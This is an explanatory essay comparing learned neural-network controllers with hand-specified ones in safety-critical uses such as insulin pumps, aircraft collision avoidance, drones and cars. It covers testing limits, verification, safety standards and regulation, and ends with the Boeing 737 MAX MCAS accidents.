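An artificial pancreas measures a person's glucose every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Many of these systems use model-predictive control, which may need more computing power than a small pump has. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate their model-predictive controller, then compared the two in a randomised crossover trial published in 2024.

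Fifteen adults took part in a trial comparing a neural network with the original controller for an artificial pancreas. One group used the network for 18 hours and then switched to the original controller, according to the trial registration reproduced in Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. The trial was open label, so participants and staff knew which controller was running. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that glucose stayed in the target range for almost the same amount of time with both, and that the network needed much less computation.

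This is good evidence that a network can reproduce an insulin controller closely enough for short, supervised use. It doesn't show that learned control is as good as specified control in general, because the network learned its doses from the specified controller. Training rewarded it for matching those doses, even where they were wrong, so the best it could aim for was equal performance, which mostly shows that the network copied the controller successfully.

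A network that learned from patients' outcomes might have found better doses or dangerous ones, and a trial of it would have compared two different ways of choosing doses. With a network that imitates an existing controller, the remaining safety question is when its doses differ from the controller's. They are most likely to differ in conditions that were rare in the training data, such as a failing sensor or an unusually large meal, and a trial of fifteen people over 18 hours may not include any of these conditions.

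A later trial, reported in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025), tested a much smaller network. Six adults used a system called AIDANET for one week and their usual treatment for another, in random order. The network was 11 Kb, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version, according to the systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with usual treatment.

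Usual care meant commercial systems that automate only part of the dosing, so the seven-point difference can't show whether the network is better than the controller it copied. A direct comparison of their doses is more relevant. The network's dose was within 0.032 units of the original controller's in 99 per cent of cases, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous. If the system chooses a dose every five minutes, the other 1 per cent amounts to about three doses a day. Whoever approves such a system should ask how large those differences were and what the patient's glucose level and trend were at the time.

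### The ACAS Xu table and its compressed copies

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, looks up turning instructions in a large table. A computer filled in the table by solving a mathematical model of aircraft encounters, using penalties that people had chosen. Engineers can read any entry, and the entries don't change.

The tables take up several gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), so researchers proposed replacing them with small neural networks. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers, so the full set has about 600,000. At four bytes each, these numbers occupy 2.4 megabytes. A two-gigabyte table would be more than 800 times larger.

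As with the insulin controller, the network's job is to copy, but here researchers have gone beyond trials and looked for mathematical proof that the network behaves safely. One property they check is that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verification software can sometimes prove this for every input in a stated range, which no number of test flights could do, but it can also fail to reach an answer. To save time, *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* checked one property on smaller versions of 27 of the networks. Nine of the smaller versions violated it, but this did not show whether the originals did.

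Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of instructions, with each turn changing the next inputs, so a proof about one instruction doesn't show that they will miss each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every instruction instantly, and an intruder that flew straight. Even under these favourable conditions, they found the early prototype unsafe.

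A collision found this way could come from an error in compressing the table into networks or from a fault in the original table. An engineer can tell which by replaying the encounter with the table in control. A collision with one set of networks also doesn't show that every compressed version is unsafe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites earlier proofs of closed-loop avoidance properties for open-source networks covering horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. Each set of networks needs its own analysis because retraining can remove one error and introduce another.

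Engineers can also keep part of the table in a hybrid called a Safety Net, which uses the network in most situations and falls back on table entries where the network is not reliable enough. In an earlier Safety Net for horizontal manoeuvres, the network took up more memory than the remaining table, so the hybrid kept most of the memory saving. The design works because the full table already gives a correct answer for every entry, and engineers can check where the network departs from it. They have no such table for checking a network that recognises pedestrians.

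### Why reinforcement learning won at drone racing

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song et al., 2023) compares two ways to fly a racing drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. One is a network trained by reinforcement learning. The other is optimal control, in which people write a model of the drone and software uses it to calculate the best commands. The network flew faster than optimal control. Song and colleagues also raced the network against three human pilots.

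Song and colleagues attribute the network's win to a better objective, not better optimisation. In optimal control, a planner usually calculates a path with a time for each point, and a controller then steers the drone along it. If a gust pushes the drone off the path, the controller steers it back, even if heading straight for the next gate would now be quicker. The network had no path to follow and was rewarded for progress through the gates, so it could respond to a gust in whatever way lost the least time. It had also trained with variations in the drone's physics, which prepared it for effects that the model left out.

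If this explanation is right, giving a specified controller a better goal could recover some of the difference. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes a form of model-predictive control that maximises progress along a track and has worked for drones and cars. The paper still concludes that reinforcement learning is now the strongest demonstrated method for control at the limit of handling. Its other examples are a network that achieved superhuman lap times in the racing game *Gran Turismo* and Swift, a drone that beat champion human pilots using only onboard sensors.

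Racing is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because the goal is simple to state, a simulator can run millions of attempts, and a crash destroys only a drone. A machine working near people would seldom need to fly at its physical limit, and a faster lap is no evidence that the machine would be safe around them.

### A fairer match between drone controllers

Few studies have systematically compared learned and specified controllers for drones. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, identified three advantages that earlier drone studies had often given only to the network:

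- **The goal.** Training adjusted the network to maximise the score used in the test. People adjusted the other controller by hand until it seemed good enough.
- **The practice task.** The network practised following fast, curving paths, while the other controller often kept settings chosen for hovering.
- **Advance information.** The network could see where the path went next, but the other controller received little or none of this information.

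Kunapuli and colleagues gave both the fixed and the learned controller all three. The fixed controller was a geometric controller, which calculates thrust and rotation from the errors in a drone's position and orientation. Software tuned its eight numbers using the same score used to train the network. Each controller then flew 1,000 simulated trials with an ordinary drone and another 1,000 with a drone carrying a fixed arm.

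The results were close. With the ordinary drone, the average position error was 12 centimetres for the network and 16 for the geometric controller. The network's overall score, out of 15, was 14.2 with the ordinary drone and 13.6 with the arm, compared with 13.4 and 13.8 for the geometric controller. The network corrected large errors faster at the start but settled slightly off target, while the geometric controller's error shrank to almost zero.

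In another simulated test, the drone with an arm had to catch a thrown ball, a task where a faster start matters because time is short. The network could use the position of the end of the arm, but the geometric controller is designed to work from the drone's centre of mass, so the team also trained a network that could use only the centre of mass.

| Time to catch the ball | Network using the arm's position | Network using the centre of mass | Geometric controller |
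|---|---|---|---|
| **0.79 seconds** | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| **1.09 seconds** | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| **1.53 seconds** | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| **1.99 seconds** | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The network caught at least twice as many balls as the readable controller when one second was available, but a designer with two seconds available would have little reason to give up the readable controller.

The network depended much more on the quality of the simulator than the geometric controller did. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one network in a simple simulation that left out the motors' delays and limits, then tested it in a simulation that included them. Its average position error was 86 centimetres, compared with 16 for a network trained with realistic motors. The geometric controller's error was 23 centimetres when tuned in the simple simulation and 18 when tuned in the realistic one. These tests were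 all run in simulation, so neither controller had to handle real air or worn propellers.

### How a weak baseline misleads

The network's average error of 12 centimetres is 25 per cent lower than the tuned geometric controller's 16 centimetres. If the comparison had instead used a hand-tuned version that missed the path by 30 centimetres on average, a researcher could truthfully have reported a 60 per cent reduction. The extra 35 percentage points would have come from better tuning of the geometric controller's eight parameters, which does not require accepting an opaque component.

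Among the nuPlan planners, the learned planner TerraZero beats the specified planner PDM-Closed by 29 points on InterPlan, but it beats SPDM, a specified planner, by only seven when SPDM has 60 candidates. TerraZero's lead therefore shrinks by about three-quarters when the specified planner can consider more manoeuvres.

Comparisons with weak learned systems are misleading in the same way. Several of the planners that PDM-Closed beat in 2023 had been trained to predict human paths, which turned out to be a poor way to train a planner to drive. Anyone who concluded from those results that learned planning was a dead end would have been wrong within two years. UniAD's planner, which Look's textbook designs beat, is also old by 2026 standards.

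A team commissioning its own comparison can make it fairer by giving both controllers the same goal, sensor data and practice conditions, and a similar budget for improvement. Ideally, people who believe in each design would tune it, because few engineers work hard on a version they expect to lose. The team should then test both controllers on scenes that neither side used for tuning. If the team tries sixteen versions of one controller and one of the other, it should choose the best of the sixteen before the final test.

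### What seems to predict the winner

A handful of studies can't establish a general rule, but four features of the task seem to explain most of the results.

The geometric controller tolerated a crude simulator because feedback corrected many of the simulator's errors in flight, whereas the network learned behaviour that suited the wrong motors. A learned controller needs a simulator that is realistic, or at least varied enough to cover real conditions. Given one, it can learn to handle effects that are hard to write as equations, as in drone racing. If a team has only a rough model and no safe way to practise on the real machine, the specified controller will probably do better.

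Reinforcement learning works better when the goal is easy to state, as it is in racing but not in ordinary driving, because it trains the network to maximize exactly the reward it is given. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that their learned drivers exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. A designer can write "stop at the stop sign" directly into a planner, but in self-play somebody has to notice that the reward omits it. When people can demonstrate a goal but can't state it, imitation may be the only practical option.

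Learning has the advantage when the input is rich, especially in perception. ACAS Xu's networks take five numbers, few enough for a table to cover the possibilities, but nobody could build such a table for camera images. In Look's experiment, the specified planners worked well only because a learned system had already reduced the images to a list of objects and a road map. The comparison therefore supports replacing a learned planner with a specified one, but not replacing learned perception.

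How much a design can improve depends on how much of it can be tuned. A geometric controller with eight settings is quick to adjust and hard to overfit, but it can't catch the fastest balls at any setting. PDM-Closed had a different limit, which its designers could raise by adding candidates. Before replacing a specified controller, engineers should find out whether more tuning would improve it, since it may only have received less work than the alternative.

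### What average scores leave out

Choosing a safety system by its average benchmark score can lead to the wrong choice, even when the benchmark works as designed. Suppose two controllers each make 10,000 trips. One scores 90 on every trip. The other scores 92 on 9,990 trips and crashes on the remaining ten, scoring zero on each. The second controller has the higher average, 91.9, despite having ten more crashes.

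In *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), FlowDrive*, a mostly learned planner, scored higher than PDM-Closed on reactive Val14 (93.0 against 92.2), but each caused 25 collisions in the 1,118 scenes. Le Large and colleagues then combined the two planners under a stricter emergency check and inspected the 16 collisions that remained. They attributed ten to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that began with a crash already unavoidable, and two more to errors in assigning blame, which left only four as evidence of weaknesses in the planners themselves.

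Val14 contains less than five hours of driving. Its scenes are harder than average, and so more dangerous, but they still can't reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 hours. The same applies to the first insulin trial, in which fifteen people used the network for 18 hours each, or 270 hours in total. To show by testing alone that a dangerous failure is that rare, a study would need far more hours of operation than any of these had.

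Small tests can still be useful if researchers publish the individual failures. Two controllers with equal crash counts may crash in the same scenes, which suggests a shared cause such as bad perception, or in different scenes, which suggests that each has a weakness the other lacks. Look compared crashes run by run and identified 31 that a different planner had avoided with the same information, which was more useful to a designer than the ten-point difference in score.

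## What it takes to show that a learned function is safe

Testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that the most critical systems need. Engineers can add evidence from the design when the controller is specified, but for most learned functions they have little more than the tests.

### How learned functions fail

A learned function may meet an input unlike anything in its training data. No training example shaped its response to such an input, so the response is partly an accident of training. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, a model will be wrong if its training data missed important cases, and adding more examples of common cases can steer it away from the rare ones. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*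 (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building. An operator might be tempted to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions are different.

Designers of specified software can also overlook a case, but they can often find the gap by inspecting the design. In a state-machine table, a missing case appears as an empty cell. They can end a program with a rule for all remaining cases, such as stopping the machine. A network's formula gives an answer for every image, so no empty cell shows which cases its training missed. The Safety Critical Systems Club therefore treats tolerance of inputs inconsistent with a system's training as a separate assurance objective.

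A network can also be wrong while reporting high confidence. Suppose a classifier gives a scan a raw score of 4 for "benign" and 0 for "malignant". A standard formula converts these into percentages:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 98%

The two percentages always add up to 100, so the network has to classify even a photograph of a shoe as benign or malignant, and may well rate it 98 per cent benign. Each percentage reflects the gap between the scores. Developers can calibrate the percentages by collecting the cases the network rated at about 90 per cent and checking that it got about 90 per cent of them right, but the result holds only for inputs like those they checked.

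The nearest equivalent in a specified system is a sensor stuck at a plausible value. A thermometer that always reads 20 degrees gives a thermostat no sign of a fault. Engineers usually deal with this by comparing two sensors. Comparing two networks protects less well if both were trained on the same images, because they may make the same mistake.

A tiny change in the input can flip a learned function's output. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, imagines a car's successive readings of one road sign as "stop sign, stop sign, stop sign, birdcage, stop sign". A thermostat that switches at 19.5 degrees also treats 19.4 and 19.6 differently, but a designer chose that boundary and can test the readings on either side of it. No one chose the boundary between a neural network's labels, which runs through a space with one dimension per pixel. In a 100-by-100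 greyscale image, there are up to 20,000 ways to change one pixel by one shade, which a computer can test quickly. But there are about 200 million ways to change two pixels this way and over a trillion ways to change three.

Finally, behaviour can shift after retraining. Developers retrain a network to correct an error, or because the conditions it works in no longer match its training data (data drift). Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so correcting the response to cyclists could change the response to pushchairs. A patch to ordinary software can also break something that used to work, but engineers can trace which parts of the program it affects and keep their evidence for the rest. After retraining a network, they can't easily show that any of the old evidence still applies.

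### The rule of three

Suppose a function completes n independent trials without failing. If its chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

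p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean trials the bound is about 3 per cent, so the function could still plausibly fail once in every 33 uses. The same rule works for hours of operation:

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| **One in 100,000 hours** | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| **One in 10 million hours** | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| **One in a billion hours** | 3 billion | 342 years |

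The last row is the standard for airliners. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft make about 100 million to a billion flights of around 90 minutes each, so the standard works out to roughly one failure in a billion hours.

For cars, the amount of testing needed depends on how much safety people demand. Human drivers in the United States have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that its cars are no worse. A fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would cover that in a year, but the company would have to put the cars on the road before it had the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public will insist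 on cars that are 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing that by testing would take 30 billion or 300 billion miles, and Kalra and Groves' scenarios suggest that many people could die in the meantime.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, but a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. A team should therefore count encounters with pedestrians instead of frames. Simulation can supply a great many encounters, but the bound then applies only to the simulated world, and the tests will miss any failure that the simulator can't produce.

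One failure during the test raises the time needed to support a rate of one in a billion hours from about three billion hours to about 4.7 billion. If the developers retrain the network to correct the fault, they have a new function, and strictly speaking the count starts again. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for ten hours a day and retrains them every month. Each version completes about 300,000 hours, so even a record with no failures can't support a failure rate below about one in 100,000 hours.

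### Specified software has the same limit

This arithmetic does not depend on how a function acquired its behaviour. If a hand-written program and a neural network have the same clean record, they have the same upper bound based on that evidence alone.

Two papers established this for ordinary software long before modern machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing could measure the failure rates that life-critical systems need. They added that running several independently written versions doesn't solve the problem, because engineers can't show that the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates an initial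 belief as evidence arrives. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, then after n clean trials the chance of another n is:

(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

A system that has run for 100,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 100,000 hours without failing.

Engineers can get past the limit for specified software only with evidence about its design. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, they first check that the requirements would make the system safe in its surroundings. They then check that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that any code serving no requirement, such as unused parts of a software library, can do no harm.

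For the York delivery robots, a requirement might be to stop before reaching anyone who comes round a corner. The robots' specification limits their speed to 0.25 metres per second near corners. An engineer can calculate the stopping distance, find the line of code that sets the limit, and in principle prove that no other line overrides it. In 2024 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a specification for using mathematics and logic to establish exact properties of software. Germany adopted it as DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

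A fixed response doesn't warrant the extra confidence if its developers skipped this work. Proving that a system meets its requirements also doesn't make it safe if the requirements are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about the surroundings among the most fault-prone parts of engineering. For example, a robot whose designers forgot about translucent doors could drive into one while following its specification perfectly.

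### How prior confidence reduces testing

Rushby expresses the value of this design evidence in a formula. Let F be the probability that the software has no faults, and let p be the chance that faulty software fails in any given hour. The probability of surviving n hours is:

S(n) = F + (1 − F)(1 − p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the hours pass, but F stays the same. Suppose p is one in a million:

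| Confidence that there are no faults | Chance of surviving a million hours | Chance of surviving a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 37% | Practically zero |
| **90%** | 94% | 90% |

Ninety per cent confidence that an airliner has no faults is still not enough, because regulators who approved ten types of aircraft on that basis could expect one to have a fault. Testing has to cover that possibility, but nobody knows p for undiscovered faults. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore assumes whichever distribution of p gives the worst prediction. Even so, Bloomfield and Rushby report that with strong prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n likely, while without it there is only an even chance of another n.

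A manufacturer can also collect the evidence in stages. Only a few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the manufacturer may need confidence for only 100,000 hours of operation, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's operation then supports a prediction for the second, when more aircraft are flying. If a fault appears, the operators have to ground the fleet while the manufacturer corrects it.

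Most learned functions can't use this shortcut, because F is close to zero. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures of machine-learning models are "too easy to find" to expect a perfect model. The developers of a pedestrian detector, for example, usually know that it misses some pedestrians. When F is zero, the first term of the formula disappears, and the team has only its test record and the rule of three.

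Rushby blames this on a lack of requirements, since a learned function has only its training data. That seems slightly too strong because, as Bensalem and colleagues note, a team can specify an acceptable error rate for an object detector fairly easily. But it lacks an explanation of why the detector's weights should achieve that rate. For a small network with few inputs, a proof can sometimes replace that explanation.

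### What verification software can prove

To verify a network, an engineer states a range of inputs and a property the output should have. Software tries to prove that every input in the range gives an output with that property. One common method is to calculate the lowest and highest values that each neuron could take. If a neuron calculates 2x − y + 1, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its value must lie between 0 and 3. The software uses each layer's ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no input in the range can change the label.

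The calculated ranges are often too wide because this method ignores how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both carry the value x, their difference is always zero, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. The software may then have to split the problem into cases according to which neurons are switched on. Even an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, with 300 neurons in its hidden layers, could in theory produce about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good software rules out most of these without examining each one, but it can still fail on larger networks.

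In 2023 Bensalem and colleagues described verification methods that could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of changing inputs. The software has since improved, and in recent rounds of VNN-COMP, an annual competition, entrants have verified some image networks with millions of weights, mostly for small changes to individual test images. The ACAS Xu proofs cover whole ranges of encounters, but for networks with only five inputs.

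Proving that a network is safe requires a precise statement of what to prove, which faster verification software would not supply. A proof that slight changes in brightness won't alter the label on one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network would recognise the same pedestrian from another angle. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, someone would first have to define mathematically which images contain one. Anyone who could do that could probably write the detector as a rule instead of training it.

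Control functions are easier, because their inputs have clear meanings. An engineer can state that an insulin controller must never increase the dose when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and verification software can check this for every combination of inputs. For perception, Bensalem and colleagues favour statistical guarantees. They define the error of a network N as:

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here f(x) is the correct answer for input x, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so G is the chance of failure on a random input. G is hard to calculate mainly because people sometimes label the same image differently when supplying the correct answers, and because somebody has to know how often each kind of input will occur. A rare but deadly situation also adds almost nothing to G, so a team may need separate error limits for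 the most dangerous situations.

### IEC 61508 and its companions

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries base their own standards on it. Its four integrity levels limit how often a continuously operating function may fail dangerously. The limit is one failure in 100,000 hours at the lowest level and between one in 100 million and one in a billion hours at the highest. Engineers can't measure such low rates for software, so the standard relies on development methods instead.

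The 2010 edition is still current. Voting on the first part of its replacement closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. It will refer to three classes of AI technology, which TR 5469 defines by the methods available for assuring them:

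- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer set by hand belongs here, and so may a learned rule that engineers have analysed and understood.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** No known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

ISO/IEC place deep-learning models mostly in classes II and III. TR 5469 provides no way to use class III technology in a safety function, even as a diagnostic aid. Developers can use it only where strict separation prevents it from affecting the safety function. TR 5469 also allows a model to keep learning in service only under that separation.

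The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* follows the same scheme. It covers class I software, and class II software if it also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. It does not cover class III. TS 22440 is still in development. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period for the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

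These classes restrict some learned functions, but they don't require anyone to compare a class II network with a fixed rule. TR 5469 describes three steps for reducing risk: safe design, then protective devices, then information for users. It covers AI only in the second step, but a designer would normally ask in the first step whether a simpler machine could avoid the hazard.

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It extends the existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI components and explains how to set safety requirements for those components and argue that they meet them. It is a "publicly available specification", an interim document that ISO must later convert into a full standard or withdraw.

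### Aviation, defence and machinery

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. It later proposed a third issue of that guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more independent systems. EASA still described the third issue as proposed in a conference paper for September 2026 (EASA, 2026).

EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) records that the first proposal was published on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's stated aims are to support the deployment of AI and maintain the current level of safety, and they do not include testing whether a function needs machine learning.

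British defence policy is similar. The cover note to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, calls it essential to embrace AI "at pace" while adopting it safely. *Implementing dependable AI in Defence key directives from JSP 936*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that projects must include AI-specific risks in their existing safety cases. Part 2 of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public.

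An earlier policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, finds a strong case for AI where it would be "demonstrably beneficial". This is a weaker test than necessity, because AI could pass it by improving on manual control.

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Such machinery must also stay within its defined task and movement space. A network whose weights no longer change doesn't evolve in service, so a manufacturer might argue that these rules don't apply to it. Manufacturers must remove hazards through safe design before adding protective measures, but the regulation doesn't specifically require them to justify using machine learning.

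### The nuclear regulators' preference for simplicity

The three nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) come closest to asking for the choice to use AI to be justified. Citing existing engineering standards, they write that a technology should be as simple as possible so that engineers can understand how it might fail. They warn that AI could "unnecessarily complicate an otherwise straightforward system", and they expect it to be very hard to justify where a failure would have very serious consequences.

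They are more favourable where AI would keep people away from danger. For example, workers sometimes handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into a sealed box. If a machine did this instead, the risk of it damaging the box might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose. But as with the radioactive tank, a remote-controlled machine might bring the same benefit.

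The regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is too strong if taken literally, because n tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3/n on that probability. But it is a fair warning about very low failure rates, and about plants where conditions differ from those in the tests.

The paper describes itself as neither a requirement nor guidance. In October 2024, a separate review by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, found existing nuclear rules generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. International experts were more cautious after working through a hypothetical AI monitoring system for a power plant. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they found the technical justification for using AI an "ongoing challenge" and concluded that being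 able to explain an AI system's output is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences.

### Justifying the choice or only the function

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it ask developers to justify choosing a learned function? |
|---|---|---|
| **IEC 61508** | 2010 edition current, new edition due in early 2027 | No, although the draft leaves out class III |
| **ISO/IEC TR 5469** | Current, with no binding requirements | No |
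| **ISO/IEC TS 22440** | In development | Not in its stated scope |
| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Current interim specification | Its subject is assurance |
| **EASA's guidance and proposed rules** | Guidance available, rules still proposals | Not among the stated aims |
| **Nuclear regulators' paper** | Published in 2024, not binding | Nearly, through its preference for the simplest technology |
| **JSP 936** | In force for UK defence | The related policy asks for a demonstrable benefit |
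| **EU Machinery Regulation** | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No, but it requires independent assessment of self-evolving safety components |

A developer could probably comply with most of these documents without considering a fixed response, but the cost of compliance is a reason to consider one. A manufacturer that uses a conventional sensor and a written rule can often follow established standards, while one that uses a learned safety component may have to pay for extra testing and an outside assessment.

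The effort needed to show that a learned function is safe gives developers a reason to describe it as unrelated to safety. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. It controls nothing and is not part of any safety system. But if less maintenance leads to more unexpected turbine shutdowns, the reactor will have to shut down more often too, and each shutdown places another demand on the reactor's protection system.

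## When fixed behaviour is the more dangerous choice

A fixed response is usually easier to check than a learned one, but people have died because a machine did exactly what its designers programmed it to do. A team that prefers fixed responses needs to know how they can cause harm and which tasks no fixed response can perform.

### Four ways a written response causes harm

A fixed response can be dangerous if its designers made a wrong assumption about a sensor. Suppose a pump fills a fuel tank until a float rises to a mark, and the designers assumed that a low float always means a low tank. If the float sticks below the mark, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows, although the pump is working and the program follows its rule.

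The specification for a fixed response may not cover every situation. For example, a self-driving car's rule for traffic lights may cover red, amber and green but not lights that have gone dark in a power cut. The car's behaviour then depends on whichever line of code happens to run.

An action that is safe in most places may be dangerous in others. Driverless cars often stop when their software can't handle a situation, and Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a stopped car can block emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by robotaxis, though nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person. The same rule can stop many cars at once. When a concert overloaded the mobile network, a group of robotaxis lost their connection and were stranded on a street away from the concert.

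Finally, a machine may keep repeating a correct action after the action has stopped helping. Suppose an insulin pump gives half a unit every five minutes while glucose is above 180 mg/dL. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, a patient at 250 needs about 2.6 units to come down to 120. Insulin takes an hour or more to have most of its effect, so the pump could give twelve doses, or six units, before the reading fell far. The first five doses were reasonable, but the other seven could make the patient dangerously ill. Designers of real pumps avoid this by subtracting the insulin that has yet to act from each new dose.

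### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some rare conditions. According to Albright (2019), Boeing wanted to correct this without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training, so it added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

If the measured angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

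The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, this led to an accident in the following steps:

1. The aircraft developed faults on 26 October 2018, and mechanics fitted a replacement sensor. It was badly calibrated and read about 21 degrees too high, but they didn't notice.
2. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but did not fully report what had happened.
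3. On 29 October a different crew took off from Jakarta. Once they retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.
4. The captain raised the nose again and MCAS lowered it again, more than 20 times.
5. The captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to keep up. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

MCAS was a feedback controller, and its designers expected each nose-down push to bring the measured angle back to normal. Because the reading was 21 degrees too high, it stayed high even as the nose dropped, and the software kept pushing. A small shortfall in each of the pilot's corrections was then enough to cause a crash. If MCAS moves the tail by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 2, and this happens eight times, the tail ends up 4 degrees out of position.

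Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who found that this assumption followed official US guidance but that the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had not examined repeated false activations, and it classed the hazard as only "major", a category below the most severe. The pilots had also never learned about MCAS. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that the investigators found no information about it in the flight manual or the crew training.

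On 10 March 2019 a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. This crew did switch off the tail motor, as Boeing had advised after the first accident. At high speed they could not move the tail by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

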